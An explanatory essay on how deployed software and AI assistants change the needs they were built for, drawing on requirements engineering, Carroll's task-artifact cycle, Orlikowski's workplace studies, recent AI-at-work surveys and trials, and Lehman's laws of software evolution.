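# How deployed systems change the needs they were built to serve, and what this means for AI trained on user feedback

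## How recorded requirements come to differ from what people need

People who commission a computer system usually begin by stating what they want from it. Developers record these requirements, build the system to meet them and test it against them. Using the system then changes the work around it. Staff drop old tasks and take on new ones, customers come to expect faster answers, and some users want things they did not want before, but the recorded requirements stay the same. Researchers in software engineering and human-computer interaction (the study of how people work with computers) have described this problem for decades. It also arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from user feedback, because these systems can influence the users whose feedback shapes them.

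In software engineering, a *need* is what a system would have to provide to serve a person or organisation, whether or not anyone has stated it. A *requirement* is a recorded statement of what a system should do, and it approximates the need. A *specification* collects requirements in enough detail for someone to build from. Large projects often write the specification in two steps. For example, the European Space Agency's software standards, quoted in *A Historical Perspective on Requirements* (Alexander, 1997), call for one document that defines the users' problem and another that describes what the software has to do, but not how.

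*Verification* checks a system against its recorded requirements, and *validation* checks whether it meets the need. A system can pass verification and fail validation when the recorded requirements don't match the need, a mismatch that Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the requirement gap. InformIT's practitioner guide *Effective Requirements Practices* distinguishes real requirements from stated ones and reports that delivered systems often miss customers' needs despite suppliers' extensive efforts to define them. Saiedian and Dale (2000), in *Requirements engineering*, argue that without a well-written specification nobody can validate that a finished system meets the user's "original needs". That phrase assumes the user still has the same needs when the system arrives.

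An AI assistant such as a chatbot starts as a language model, a program that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make it helpful, so developers also train or adjust it using *approval feedback*, which consists of people's ratings, choices, clicks or comparisons. Commonly, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

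People cannot rate every answer that comes up in training, so the developers train a second model, the *preference model*, to predict which output people will favour by giving each answer a score. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. The assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. The preference model, a stored approximation of what certain people favoured at a certain time, serves much of the purpose that a specification serves in ordinary software.

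### Five ways a requirement can come to differ from a need

Suppose a company that installs and repairs boilers has six clerks who answer customers' emails. In January it buys an AI assistant to draft the replies, and the office manager and the supplier agree on a page of requirements. A clerk sends each draft unchanged, edits it or throws it away. The supplier uses those choices as approval feedback to retrain the assistant every few months.

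The simplest failure is to record a need incorrectly. The clerks knew what they needed and told the supplier's analyst that customers hate long emails and want the answer at the top. The analyst wrote "replies under 80 words", and the drafts now leave out the instructions for shutting off the gas. Meilir Page-Jones, whose 1980 guide to structured design Alexander excerpts, thought that wrongly recorded needs endangered projects more than any other single factor. He described analysts who filled specifications with computing jargon and then expected users to accept them as true accounts of their needs, leaving users and designers "two peoples separated by a common document". Approval feedback can go wrong in the same way. If the supplier asks the clerks on screen which draft "reads better", their answers record an opinion about style when the company needed one about accuracy.

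Sometimes a need goes unrecorded because nobody knew they had it. No one told the analyst that a reply must never offer a repair date without a check of the engineers' rota. The clerks had always glanced at the rota on the wall before typing a date, and did not think of this as a rule. Somebody notices the missing requirement in the first week, when the assistant drafts an email offering Tuesday and every engineer is away on a course that day. Grønbæk (1991), in *Prototyping and Active User Involvement in System Development*, explains why such gaps are so common. Much of people's work rests on tacit knowledge, which they notice only when something breaks down. Users also have little practice in saying what they want from a computer system, and they may not know what the technology could do for them. Designers' goals therefore change during the work. Gasson, in *Design is Situated and Emergent*,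 describes how designers begin with the goals they understand, then add some and discard others when users try the design out and no longer see a need for them.

Outside events can also make requirements wrong. In the spring, a new consumer law obliges the company to tell customers how to complain. The requirements the manager signed were correct at the time but are now out of date, and the assistant did not cause the change. Kelly (2004), in *Why do requirements change?*, counts such events among the causes of changing requirements and remarks that many people in information technology have given up looking for stable ones. Some had done so long before. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, describe how the requirements of NASA's space shuttle programme changed while IBM was writing the main flight software, so the team built it in 17 rounds over 31 months,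 from 1977 to 1980.

By summer the assistant has changed the work. Customers who used to phone now write because they get a reply in ten minutes, and an hour later they write again with a follow-up. The clerks type very little and spend the day reading drafts. It is easy to miss a wrong part number in a fluent paragraph, so they need the drafts to show which facts come from the customer's file. They didn't need this in January, when they looked up the facts and wrote the emails themselves. The drafting assistant has become part of the activity it was meant to support, which makes it what the software engineer Meir Lehman called an E-type program.

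The remaining change is in the manager. In January she wanted short, dry, slightly blunt emails that sounded like the firm. After reading thousands of warm, polished drafts, she finds the old emails rude and would now reject a draft in the style she first asked for. Her clerks' choices have shifted the same way. Approval of the assistant has risen partly because their tastes have changed. But perhaps customers had always disliked the bluntness and the drafts made her see it, in which case she has discovered an old need rather than acquired a new want. The clerks' clicks would look the same in both cases.

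### McCracken and Jackson's objection to fixed requirements

For a long time, the standard plan for a software project left little room for requirements to change. Under the "waterfall" or "life cycle" model, a team analyses the requirements, freezes them, and then designs, builds and tests in that order. *The Systems Development Dilemma* (Fitzgerald, 1994), a review of the arguments for and against formal development methods, says the model is attractive because managers can compare actual with expected costs at the end of each phase, and specialists can each take the phase that suits their skills. The British government made one method of this kind mandatory. Winston Royce, whose 1970 article many people take as the founding text of the waterfall, actually advised building a new kind of program twice and delivering the second version, according to Larman and Basili.

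Daniel McCracken and Michael Jackson, two writers on programming, made the best-known early objection in a 1981 book chapter, "A Minority Dissenting Position", and a four-page paper, *Life cycle concept considered harmful* (McCracken and Jackson, 1982). They argued that users cannot fully know their requirements in advance and that development itself changes the setting the system is meant for. A student's notes on the paper (nealtran1905, 2015) also include a complaint about the assumption that one scheme, in this case ten stages from organisational analysis to review and evaluation, could suit every project.

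Fitzgerald reports that McCracken and Jackson, in their 1981 chapter, compared freezing requirements to deciding on every purchase at the door of a supermarket. The comparison works well for showing that people don't yet know what they need, since a shopper who has not walked the aisles does not know what is on offer. It works less well for the claim that a new system changes what people need, because one shopper's purchases don't change how a supermarket arranges its shelves, while office workers do reorganize their work around a new system.

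Other software engineers soon took up the point about ignorance. In 1986 Frederick Brooks called it "fundamentally wrong" to assume that one can specify a satisfactory system in advance. That same year, David Parnas and Paul Clements wrote that the ideal sequence is impractical partly because users seldom know exactly what they want. This is a weaker position than McCracken and Jackson's. A client who cannot say what she needs may still have definite needs, which a patient enough analyst could find. But if development changes the setting, some of her future needs are not yet settled, so even a patient analyst could not find them in advance.

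The evidence for this was mostly professional experience. Fitzgerald's review shows that many experienced people agreed, but their agreement doesn't establish how often or how much needs change. One of the review's few figures comes from a 1988 study by Marvin Zelkowitz, which found that half of all design activity took place outside the design phase. This suggests that development doesn't divide neatly into phases, but it doesn't show whether the needs themselves had changed. Practitioners' later remarks have the same limitation. In an interview quoted by Blodgett (2024), Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas, who wrote *The Pragmatic Programmer*, described a "Heisenberg effect" in which "delivering the software changes the user's perception of the requirements". The name refers to the idea in physics that observing a thing disturbs it. A user's perception might change because she sees an old need more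 clearly or because she has a new one, and the remark doesn't distinguish between the two.

Written requirements are still useful. Parnas and Clements denied that real projects follow the rational order, but they recommended writing the documents as if the project had, so that later maintainers can understand the system without retracing how it was worked out. Verification also needs a record to check against, even an outdated one. But by McCracken and Jackson's argument, a correct record may not stay correct, even without outside changes.

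### What better questioning can and cannot fix

A more careful analyst could have prevented the 80-word rule by reading it back to the clerks. The rota would have been harder to discover by asking, but a trial would probably have exposed it. Grønbæk worked with dental assistants and municipal caseworkers on a method for such trials, in which users do something close to their real work on an unfinished version, with simulated functions and sample data, so that breakdowns happen while the designers can still respond to them. No interview in January could have revealed the consumer law, because it did not exist yet. But the law doesn't depend on which assistant the company buys or how it changes its requirements, so the company can watch for the law and add a line to the requirements.

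The clerks' need for marked facts and the manager's taste for warmth are harder to deal with because neither existed in January, so no question could have uncovered them. Someone might have predicted them, and a firm that had watched a similar office adopt a similar assistant would have predicted better than most. But the prediction would have to be about a particular system. If the assistant had only suggested opening lines, the clerks would still have looked up their own facts, and the manager's taste might not have changed. What people will need therefore depends partly on what the supplier decides to build, but the supplier is asking them about their needs in order to make that decision.

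Needs can change again after the requirements are corrected. Once the drafts mark which facts come from the customer's file, the clerks may stop checking those facts, and a mistake in the file then reaches the customer. The company now needs a way to catch errors in the file, which mattered less when a clerk looked at every entry.

We can judge the clerks' case by a fixed purpose, since customers should get correct answers in December just as in January. We have no such standard for the manager's change of taste. In January she would have called the December emails gushing, but by December she calls the January ones rude. If the supplier retrains the assistant on the latest choices, it adopts her December taste without anyone having decided that it should, and the assistant's own drafts helped to form those choices.

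## The task-artifact cycle: how a new tool changes the work it was built for

Once the boiler company's clerks were checking drafts instead of typing emails, they needed something from the assistant that nobody could have asked for in January. John Carroll and Robert Campbell, two psychologists at IBM, named this pattern the *task-artifact cycle* in 1988. An artifact here is anything people make for others to use, such as a program, a manual or a training course. Carroll developed the idea with Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson in a 1991 book chapter, and again with Rosson in a 1992 article, *Getting Around the Task-Artifact Cycle*.

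In the task-artifact cycle, designers study the tasks people have now, draw up requirements and build a tool. The tool makes some things easier and others awkward or impossible, so people start to work differently. They drop some tasks, take up new ones and come to expect different things of a computer. When designers study the work again, they find new requirements, and the tool they build to meet them changes the work once more. Carroll (1988), in *Evaluation, Description and Invention*, put the central claim very strongly: "Any artifact fundamentally alters the tasks for which it was designed."

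A redesign is a turn of the cycle only if the task itself has changed. Apple's Lisa, an early office computer with a screen that imitated a desk, had a menu command called Tear Off, which produced a fresh sheet from a pad of stationery. Some users tried to tear the sheet off by sweeping the pointer across the screen, but they soon learned that this didn't work. Folders gave more trouble, because the user had to tear a new one off a "folder pad". Later desktop systems changed the command to Make New Folder. The task stayed the same, because users had wanted an empty folder all along and the designers had given them a confusing way to get it.

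### From the typewriter to the desktop

Carroll's main example starts with secretaries who typed documents on typewriters. Designers of the first word processors modelled the function keys, the display and the command names on typewriting so that secretaries could rely on what they already knew. Secretaries were a new market. When Carroll's group began to study secretaries learning word processors in 1981, most people who edited text on computers were still programmers revising code.

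Word processors then changed what office staff did and expected. Once people were used to typing on a screen, they were ready for other electronic office tools, such as calculators, calendars, mail and databases. The typewriter was a poor model for a machine that did all of this. Designers now had to present many kinds of office work together. The desktop, with its folders, clipboard and waste basket, did this better, which completed one turn of the cycle.

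Desktop systems let people keep a report, a mailbox and a spreadsheet open at once, but people then needed a way to manage them all on one small screen. In 1987 Stuart Card and Austin Henderson presented Rooms, a system based on their analysis of the services and data that people tend to use at the same time. Each "room" held the windows for one kind of work, and the user moved between rooms instead of searching through all the open windows.

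The example is clear, but Carroll tells it in a few sentences and did not measure office work before and after each change. Better hardware could explain part of the history. Early word processors ran on machines with small, low-resolution monochrome displays, and designers might have moved to the desktop as soon as screens improved, regardless of what secretaries had come to expect. Some of the needs also existed before computers. Office workers kept appointments on paper long before they had electronic calendars, and Carroll cites a 1984 study that examined their desk calendars to find out what an electronic one should do. In that case the need stayed the same, and people began to expect the computer to meet it. Rooms is better evidence for the cycle because nobody had to manage overlapping windows before computers displayed them.

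### Scenarios and claims

If tools keep changing the work, researchers who test them one at a time will always lag behind. Carroll called this the "evaluation dilemma". Nobody can evaluate something before it exists, so evaluation trails development. In his example, a 1979 experiment, programmers studied short programs for 25 minutes and then had 20 minutes to rebuild them from memory. They remembered tangled programs less well than at least one of the orderly, "structured" kinds, but structured programming was already standard practice by the time the results came out.

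Carroll and Rosson's remedy was to consider how a tool will change the work while still designing it. Designers write *scenarios*, short stories about a particular person using the tool to do a particular thing. For each scenario they write down *claims*, which are guesses about the good and bad effects a feature of the tool will have on the user. Carroll argued that designers make such claims anyway, because every icon, menu and command name rests on an assumption about how users think. Writing the claims down lets other people dispute those assumptions and check them against what users do.

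Rosson and Carroll (1995), in *Integrating Task and Software Development for Object-Oriented Applications*, applied the method to a program for keeping track of references. In one scenario, a user adds a conference paper, and the designers considered letting users give each reference a nickname. A name based on the user's experience and the article's content could mean more to her than a standard citation. But people are unreliable at making up names, so she might choose a quirky one, forget it and waste time searching. If the designers went ahead with the feature, they would know to watch for these problems.

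The same exercise would have been useful at the boiler company. Before the supplier built anything, someone could have written a scenario in which a clerk approves a complete draft, and added the claim that complete drafts save typing but make clerks less likely to notice a wrong part number, because they no longer look it up. The supplier could then have predicted that clerks would need marked facts.

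Rosson and Carroll found that around a dozen key scenarios had given a good specification in their earlier projects, but they also described what designers leave out when they first imagine how people will use a new system. Most early scenarios are "how-to" scenarios about basic tasks. Designers can't write a scenario in which the user tries to understand an unexpected response until somebody has worked out in detail how the system responds. Even in the small reference program, the first description of a conference paper had no date or place for the conference, and the designer noticed this only when she turned to a scenario about formatting references. The conditions of the test also favored the method, since Rosson built the program, Carroll played the user, and both had helped to invent the method.

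Simulation can reduce some of the guesswork. Carroll cites researchers who studied dictation to a computer in 1983 by simulating speech recognition that no machine could yet provide. Users' reactions in a simulation are real, but these users are new to the tool. It takes months of observation to see how people in an office reorganize their work around it, so Carroll recommended case studies that follow real users at work long enough for passing effects to fade.

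### Consequential requirements

In a 1993 conference paper, *The Change and Evolution of Requirements as a Challenge to the Practice of Software Engineering*, Susan Harker, Ken Eason and John Dobson sorted requirements into six types by what causes them to change. One type, which they called enduring, stays fairly stable because it belongs to the core of what an organisation does. The other five change, and the boiler company could encounter all of them.

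| Type | Where the change comes from | Example at the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable | The world outside the organisation | A new law on complaints |
| Emergent | People's growing understanding as they discuss the system | The unspoken rule about checking the engineers' rota |
| Consequential | Use of the system, and what users become through using it | Drafts that mark which facts come from the customer's file |
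| Adaptive | Variation in the task from one case to the next | A way to set the usual format aside for a distressed customer |
| Migration | The move from the old arrangement to the new | A period in which the old mailbox and the assistant both work |

Emergent and consequential requirements are easy to confuse because both tend to appear after work on the system has begun. A *consequential requirement* is one that exists only because of an earlier system, so we can tell the two apart by asking whether the requirement would exist if the company had never introduced the system. The rule about the rota would still exist, so it is emergent, while the requirement to mark facts is consequential.

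This test is harder to apply to a real organisation. *Improving Task Modelling to Support the Co-Evolution of Information Systems* (Paquette, 2005) reconstructs seven years of the software's history at Western Ag, a Canadian laboratory that tests soil for farmers. The laboratory opened in 1997 with a system built in Microsoft Excel, replaced it with a custom program in 2000 and added a central database in 2002. Paquette interviewed an employee who had taken part in both rebuilds and identified nine changes in the laboratory's work that had forced changes in the software. This history fits Meir Lehman's law of continuing change, which holds that a program in use must keep changing or it will satisfy people less and less.

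Most of the nine changes seem to have come from outside the software. Farmers who wanted to grow winter wheat needed their fields sampled at two depths, so the program had to add the two nitrogen readings. Some field representatives began writing map coordinates in a different format. The largest change came when the laboratory could no longer handle the number of samples. Western Ag opened a second site to do the early steps, and the developers had to write separate programs for the two kinds of site and move the data to a shared server.

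Two of the changes may be consequential, meaning that the program itself caused them. Technicians began to summarise past records to predict how many samples would arrive each week or month, and to check quality-control results for values far from the average. The forecasts needed no new data, because the program already stored the records. Perhaps the technicians thought of forecasting because the records were there, or perhaps they had always wanted forecasts and could now make them easily. Paquette's account doesn't settle this. He recognised that software and work change each other, but he chose to study how work changes software, and a list of changes in the work that altered the program would naturally leave out changes that the program caused.

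### Two years in a customer-support department

Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, studied the other direction. In *Improvising Organizational Transformation over Time* (1996), she described two years in the customer-support department of an American software company she called Zeta. In 1992 the department introduced a system for tracking customers' problems, which it had built on Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and databases. Orlikowski interviewed and observed the staff in the first months and returned in 1994.

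Managers wanted a better record of calls. Specialists had often worked from scraps of paper and left little trace of how they solved a problem. With the new system, they typed each step into a shared database as they went. Searching the database for similar past cases soon became a new part of their job. Managers also used the entries to judge people's work, so the specialists worried about how they came across in writing and worded their entries carefully.

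Other changes built on these. The managers divided the department so that junior specialists took the calls and passed hard ones to senior partners. Many juniors were reluctant to hand problems over, and the managers then appointed intermediaries to do it for them. Specialists started to browse each other's open cases and offer help without being asked. Overseas support offices joined the system, and people in other departments wanted to see the records, so the support managers had to decide who could read what.

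The need to control access was a consequential requirement, one that the new system created. While the notes were on scraps of paper, few outsiders had reason to want them, and the department had no need to control who saw them. The shared database made the notes worth reading, so the department had to manage access. Nobody had planned the whole sequence. Orlikowski found that staff and managers made some changes deliberately and others without intending to, and that each change created the conditions for the next.

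Her evidence is stronger than Carroll's history of the desktop because she saw the department at two points and could ask people why they had changed what they did. But it comes from a single department, whose managers were changing job roles and appraisal methods during the same two years. The database made it possible for juniors to pass on a case with its full history, but managers still had to decide that juniors should do so.

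### AI at work

Office AI systems can do many more kinds of tasks than a call-tracking database, so they can change the work around them in more ways. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, studied its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of sessions with Claude Code, its programming assistant, from February and August 2025.

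The staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before. If we can multiply the two estimates, about 16% of all their work would not have been done without Claude. This extra work included interactive data dashboards, documentation, tests, and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run by hand. Fixes for small annoyances, which staff called "papercuts", made up 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks.

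The 27% is hard to estimate because each person had to imagine the past year without Claude and guess what they would have done. The session records can't be used to check these guesses, since they show what kind of task a person did, not whether the person would have done it anyway. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and employees of an AI company may be inclined to speak well of its product. Of the 207 people Anthropic wrote to directly, 31% replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. The figure describes one group in 2025 that was using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced.

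Even if the figure is right, work that would not otherwise have been done can arise in two ways. The assistant can make it practical to meet an existing need. For example, an engineer may have wanted a dashboard for years without having a free week to build it, until Claude made it quick to build. The assistant can also create a new need, such as checking large amounts of code that no colleague wrote. One employee estimated that their work had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its code and work out what it did.

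Checking may in turn become harder. Several engineers worried that they were losing skills they no longer practised. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need programming skill to supervise Claude and may lose it by relying on Claude. One engineer said that debugging by hand used to teach them how a whole system worked, because they had to read so much that turned out to be irrelevant. Another deliberately did some tasks without Claude to stay sharp. If the worry is justified, these engineers will need code that is easier to check than what they needed when they first adopted the assistant.

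The session records show that people were also handing over different work. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 9.9%. These are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much total planning grew. Some of the shift came from better models. Staff also described learning what to delegate, and one compared it to using Google Maps at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

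### Whether the tool decides how the work changes

One objection to Carroll's statement that *any* artifact alters its tasks is that it sounds like *technological determinism*, the view that a technology's own features determine how people will live and work with it. If that view were right, a designer who understood the tool well enough could predict what would happen in any office that bought it.

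In her 1996 study, Orlikowski criticised accounts of change that treat technology as a force acting on organisations from outside. She developed her alternative in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), where she argued that people *enact* a technology. Its effects on an organisation come from what people repeatedly do with it, and different groups can use the same product in very different ways. Zeta's support staff used Notes to share problems and solve them together. At a large consulting firm that also bought Notes, many consultants used it for little more than email and moving files. They had to account for their time to clients, competed with one another for promotion, and saw little reason to share what they knew.

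The comparison is imperfect because Zeta's staff had a system designed around their daily work, while the consultants had a general product and had to find uses for it. Still, it shows that buying a tool doesn't necessarily change the work much. Anthropic's interviews suggest the same within one company. Some engineers said they now worked with Claude far more than with any colleague, and one said that 80–90% of their questions went to it, but about half of the interviewees reported no change in how they collaborated with their team.

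Designers can't count on people using a tool as intended. Mørch (2013), in *Predecessor Artifacts*, recalls a community-computing project in Blacksburg, Virginia, where Carroll found that people used a virtual model of the town in ways its designers hadn't anticipated. Mørch also studied a chain of petrol stations in Norway that introduced a new platform for work and training between 2001 and 2004. The older tools remained as backups.

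Orlikowski's reply refutes the strong version of the cycle, in which every tool transforms its task in a way fixed by its design. A weaker version still holds, closer to Carroll, Kellogg and Rosson's 1991 description of artifacts as offering some possibilities to users and closing off others. The specialists at Zeta could not have browsed each other's cases while the notes were on scraps of paper. The database let them do it, and they had a reason to because people in their department gained by helping one another. This makes a feature's effects harder for a designer to predict, because they also depend on the workplace. The prediction that shared records would lead people to offer help was true of Zeta's support staff but would probably have been false of the consultants.

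### What case studies cannot settle

These studies establish that tools sometimes change the work they were meant for, and Orlikowski's shows in detail how this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does. Carroll chose products that had become famous, and Orlikowski wrote about a department that had changed a great deal. Researchers also have less to publish when a new system makes no difference. To estimate a rate, someone would have to pick systems before knowing what became of them, follow them all, and count how many changed the work.

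Case studies also lack a comparison with the same workplace without the tool. Zeta might have split its support staff into junior and senior lines anyway as the company grew. The usual solution is to assign the tool at random. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. That gap is another reason to be careful with people's own estimates, such as Anthropic's 27%.

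When METR tried to continue this research with newer AI tools, some developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI, as it reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Others joined but held back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand. METR decided it could no longer rely on the design and began changing it.

The missing tasks distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experimenters see only seven tasks and measure a saving of about 14%.

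The refusals are a sign that these developers' working habits had changed, but they don't show that the developers could no longer work without AI, since people may refuse to give up a tool they can manage without. Such refusals also make it harder to compare work with and without a tool as it spreads, because fewer people will agree to go without it. An employer who wants to know how an assistant changes the work has the best chance of finding out at the start, by introducing it in some randomly chosen offices several months before the others.

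## Lehman's laws of software evolution

Case studies of single workplaces accumulate slowly, but most software companies keep a record of every version they release. Meir Lehman, who coined the term *E-type program*, began with such records. In the late 1960s he studied how IBM developed software, hoping to make its programmers more productive. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the study had no effect on IBM's practices, but it started a field of research. Between 1974 and 1996 Lehman, by then at Imperial College London, formulated eight "laws" about what happens to programs after people start using them.

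Part of Lehman's explanation resembles the task-artifact cycle, in which a program and the activity it serves keep changing each other. Researchers often call this *co-evolution*. His laws also cover other reasons for changing a program, so they are weaker evidence for co-evolution than they first appear.

### S-type, P-type and E-type programs

Lehman first limited his laws to large programs, but size was a poor criterion because programs of similar size could develop quite differently. In 1980 he classified programs by their relation to the world instead.

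An *S-type* program (S for "specified") has a complete and fixed specification, so a mathematician could in principle prove whether the program meets it. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers needs no further changes once it is correct.

A *P-type* program (P for "problem-solving") deals with a problem that people can state exactly but cannot solve exactly in practice. The rules of chess are exact, but no computer can examine every possible game, so a chess program relies on approximations. Its developers may improve the approximations for years while the rules stay the same.

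An *E-type* program (E for "evolutionary") serves to "mechanize a human or societal activity" (Lehman, 1980, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, quoted in Colyer, 2020, under the same title). A payroll system and the boiler company's drafting assistant are both examples.

Only the E-type program changes the thing it models. A payroll system models how a company pays its staff, and once the system is running, the company pays them in the ways it allows. By contrast, a program that computes greatest common divisors doesn't change the divisors, and a chess program doesn't change the rules of chess. Lehman wrote that an E-type program "has become a part of the world it models". A complete model would therefore have to include the program itself and everything people do because of it, but developers have to write the program before any of that has happened.

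A program's type depends on how people use it as well as on its code. The chess program is E-type when a chess club trains its members with it, because the training changes their play and may change what they want from the program.

### The eight laws

Lehman published three laws in 1974 and had five by 1980. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) set out all eight. The laws apply only to E-type programs.

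| Law | What it states |
|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | Developers must keep adapting a program in use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. |
| II. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex unless developers work to prevent this. |
| III. Self-regulation | The way a program evolves regulates itself, so measures of it vary around steady trends. |
| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | The average rate of useful work on a program stays the same throughout its life. |
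| V. Conservation of familiarity | The average amount of new content per release stays the same, because people can absorb only so much at once. |
| VI. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. |
| VII. Declining quality | Users will see a program's quality as falling unless developers rigorously maintain and adapt it. |
| VIII. Feedback system | Developing a program is a feedback process with many loops, and people can improve it only if they treat it as one. |

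Laws II to V mainly describe the work of developing a program. The other four laws (continuing change, continuing growth, declining quality and the feedback system) relate to what users need or how they judge the program they have.

### Why users keep asking for changes

Lehman separated the laws of continuing change and continuing growth because he thought they had different causes, though he conceded that they differ little at first sight.

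Continuing change comes from a mismatch between a program and the activity it serves. Lehman attributed part of the mismatch to the program itself, because developing, installing and running it changes the activity. Once the boiler company's customers were writing instead of phoning, the assistant had to handle questions that had never come by email. The new consumer law also caused a mismatch, although the assistant did not bring about that law. The law of continuing change covers both cases, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence that programs change the needs they serve.

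Continuing growth starts with the features developers leave out. No first version does everything its buyers want, because money, time, technology and the developers' understanding are limited. Users then do the missing parts by hand. Suppose the supplier knew about the engineers' rota but found it too expensive to connect the assistant to it. A clerk now has to read each draft, open the rota, find a free date and type it in. In January this is one manual step among many, but by summer it is the slowest part of the job and the clerks complain about it every week. Lehman wrote that omitted features become "bottlenecks and irritants". The clerks' complaints reflect a need they had all along, which the assistant has made more pressing.

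Lehman gives two causes for declining quality. Some of the assumptions behind the program go out of date, so it suits its surroundings less well. Users also become harder to please as they gain experience and see what rival products can do. A customer who was delighted in February to get a reply in ten minutes may be annoyed by the same wait in November, when her energy supplier answers in ten seconds. Lehman thought that quality must ultimately depend on users' satisfaction, and by that standard it has fallen even if the replies are as good as ever. The customer may have learned what is possible or come to care more about speed, but Lehman did not separate these two changes.

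The law of the feedback system connects these causes. Users report faults and ask for features, managers decide what to pay for, developers release a new version, and users then make more requests. Some feedback speeds up growth, as when a popular feature attracts users who want more like it, and some slows it down, as when developers have to tidy up code they wrote in a hurry. A faster team therefore may not clear its backlog, because the requests prompted by each release will also arrive sooner.

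### The software uncertainty principle

In 1989 Lehman published his *software uncertainty principle*. Herraiz and colleagues quote his short version: "No E-type program can ever be relied upon to be correct."

Lehman starts from the fact that a real-world activity has unlimited detail, while a program is finite. Developers therefore make assumptions about what they can ignore and what will stay the same. They write some of these down and make others without noticing. The assumptions may all be reasonable at the time, but the world changes, partly because of the program, and more of them become false unless someone finds and corrects them. Nobody knows in advance which false assumption will matter or what the program will do as a result.

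A correct program can therefore become unsatisfactory with no change to its code. Suppose that under the boiler company's specification, the assistant treats a second email from the same customer within a day as a complaint and passes it to the manager. This works at first, because few people write twice in a day unless they are angry. Then customers get used to fast replies and start sending cheerful follow-up questions within the hour. These fill the manager's inbox, and she misses a real complaint. The code still meets the specification, but the assistant's speed has changed how customers write, so a second email is no longer a reliable sign of a complaint.

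Verification would not catch this, because a proof can show that the code meets the specification, but whether the code serves the company also depends on how customers behave. Lehman wrote that an E-type program may be "formally correct but useless", and that a program that breaks its specification may still be quite usable. According to Colyer, he also argued that developers can always divide an E-type program into modules small enough to be S-type. Every module of the assistant could then be provably correct while the assistant still sends the manager the wrong emails.

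The principle doesn't specify how often such failures happen or how serious they are. Some are easy to watch for. The company could track what share of the emails it flags turn out to be complaints, and change the rule when that share drops. But it can only do this for assumptions someone has noticed.

### From OS/360 to Linux

Lehman based the first version of his laws on a single program, OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframes. He had figures on about 26 releases and sub-releases, including the number of modules in each. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues report in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* that the system grew fairly smoothly, with small ripples, up to release 21, after which its size became erratic.

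The smooth growth surprised Lehman because nobody had planned it. Budgets, managers' attitudes and the gaps between releases had all varied, so he concluded that feedback was regulating the system's growth. He attributed the erratic growth at the end to a different kind of feedback, which had made the system grow too fast between releases 19 and 20. He may be right, but since feedback can be used to explain both smooth and erratic growth, the idea needs evidence from more than one program.

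Critics complained that the analysis was not statistically significant. Lehman replied that he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistics and could hardly have done so, since even in the best case he had "only some twenty data points". He had looked at about five systems. He also admitted that he called his observations laws partly because of "a strong intuition".

Lehman and his colleagues next examined Fastwire, a financial transaction system sold by the British company Logica and used at about a hundred sites. Over five years it grew from 977 modules to 2,699. They wrote that the data supported the laws, "or better does not contradict" them. The data covered about 100 releases, but they analysed only 21, mainly because many of the others were small repairs that left the system the same size. Leaving these out doesn't affect the total growth, but it makes growth look more regular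 from release to release.

Other researchers were already finding that some of the laws did not hold for every system. In 1988 Shamim Pirzada compared versions of the Unix operating system from a research laboratory, a university and a commercial group. All three kept growing, but only the commercial versions followed the other laws. The university versions grew at an increasing rate, although the laws predicted that complexity would slow their growth.

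Testing the laws became much easier once open-source projects put their full histories online. Herraiz and colleagues reviewed the main studies and found that all of them supported continuing change and continuing growth, while most contradicted increasing complexity, organisational stability and familiarity. In one study of 705 releases of nine programs, only continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine.

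The results also depend on how researchers measure a program. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, was growing faster and faster. Lehman called this an anomaly and objected that they had counted lines of code, whereas he counted modules. But he had never specified a measure in the laws. In 2010 Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson found that the acceleration had ended when Linux's developers changed how they organised releases, and that growth had been steady since then. They judged that Linux fit most of the laws.

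Large samples have problems too. Stefan Koch measured 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and found that about 60% grew steadily or at a slowing rate, as the laws predict. But two-thirds of the projects had a single developer, and the site held many abandoned ones. An abandoned project's growth doesn't accelerate, so the project appears to follow the laws. The projects that didn't fit the prediction were usually the large ones with many contributors, which are closer to the programs Lehman had in mind.

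### Web applications, a C library and Java projects

*Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016) followed 30 projects, including WordPress and Drupal, written in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. It reported statistically significant support for only two of Lehman's laws, continuing change and continuing growth.

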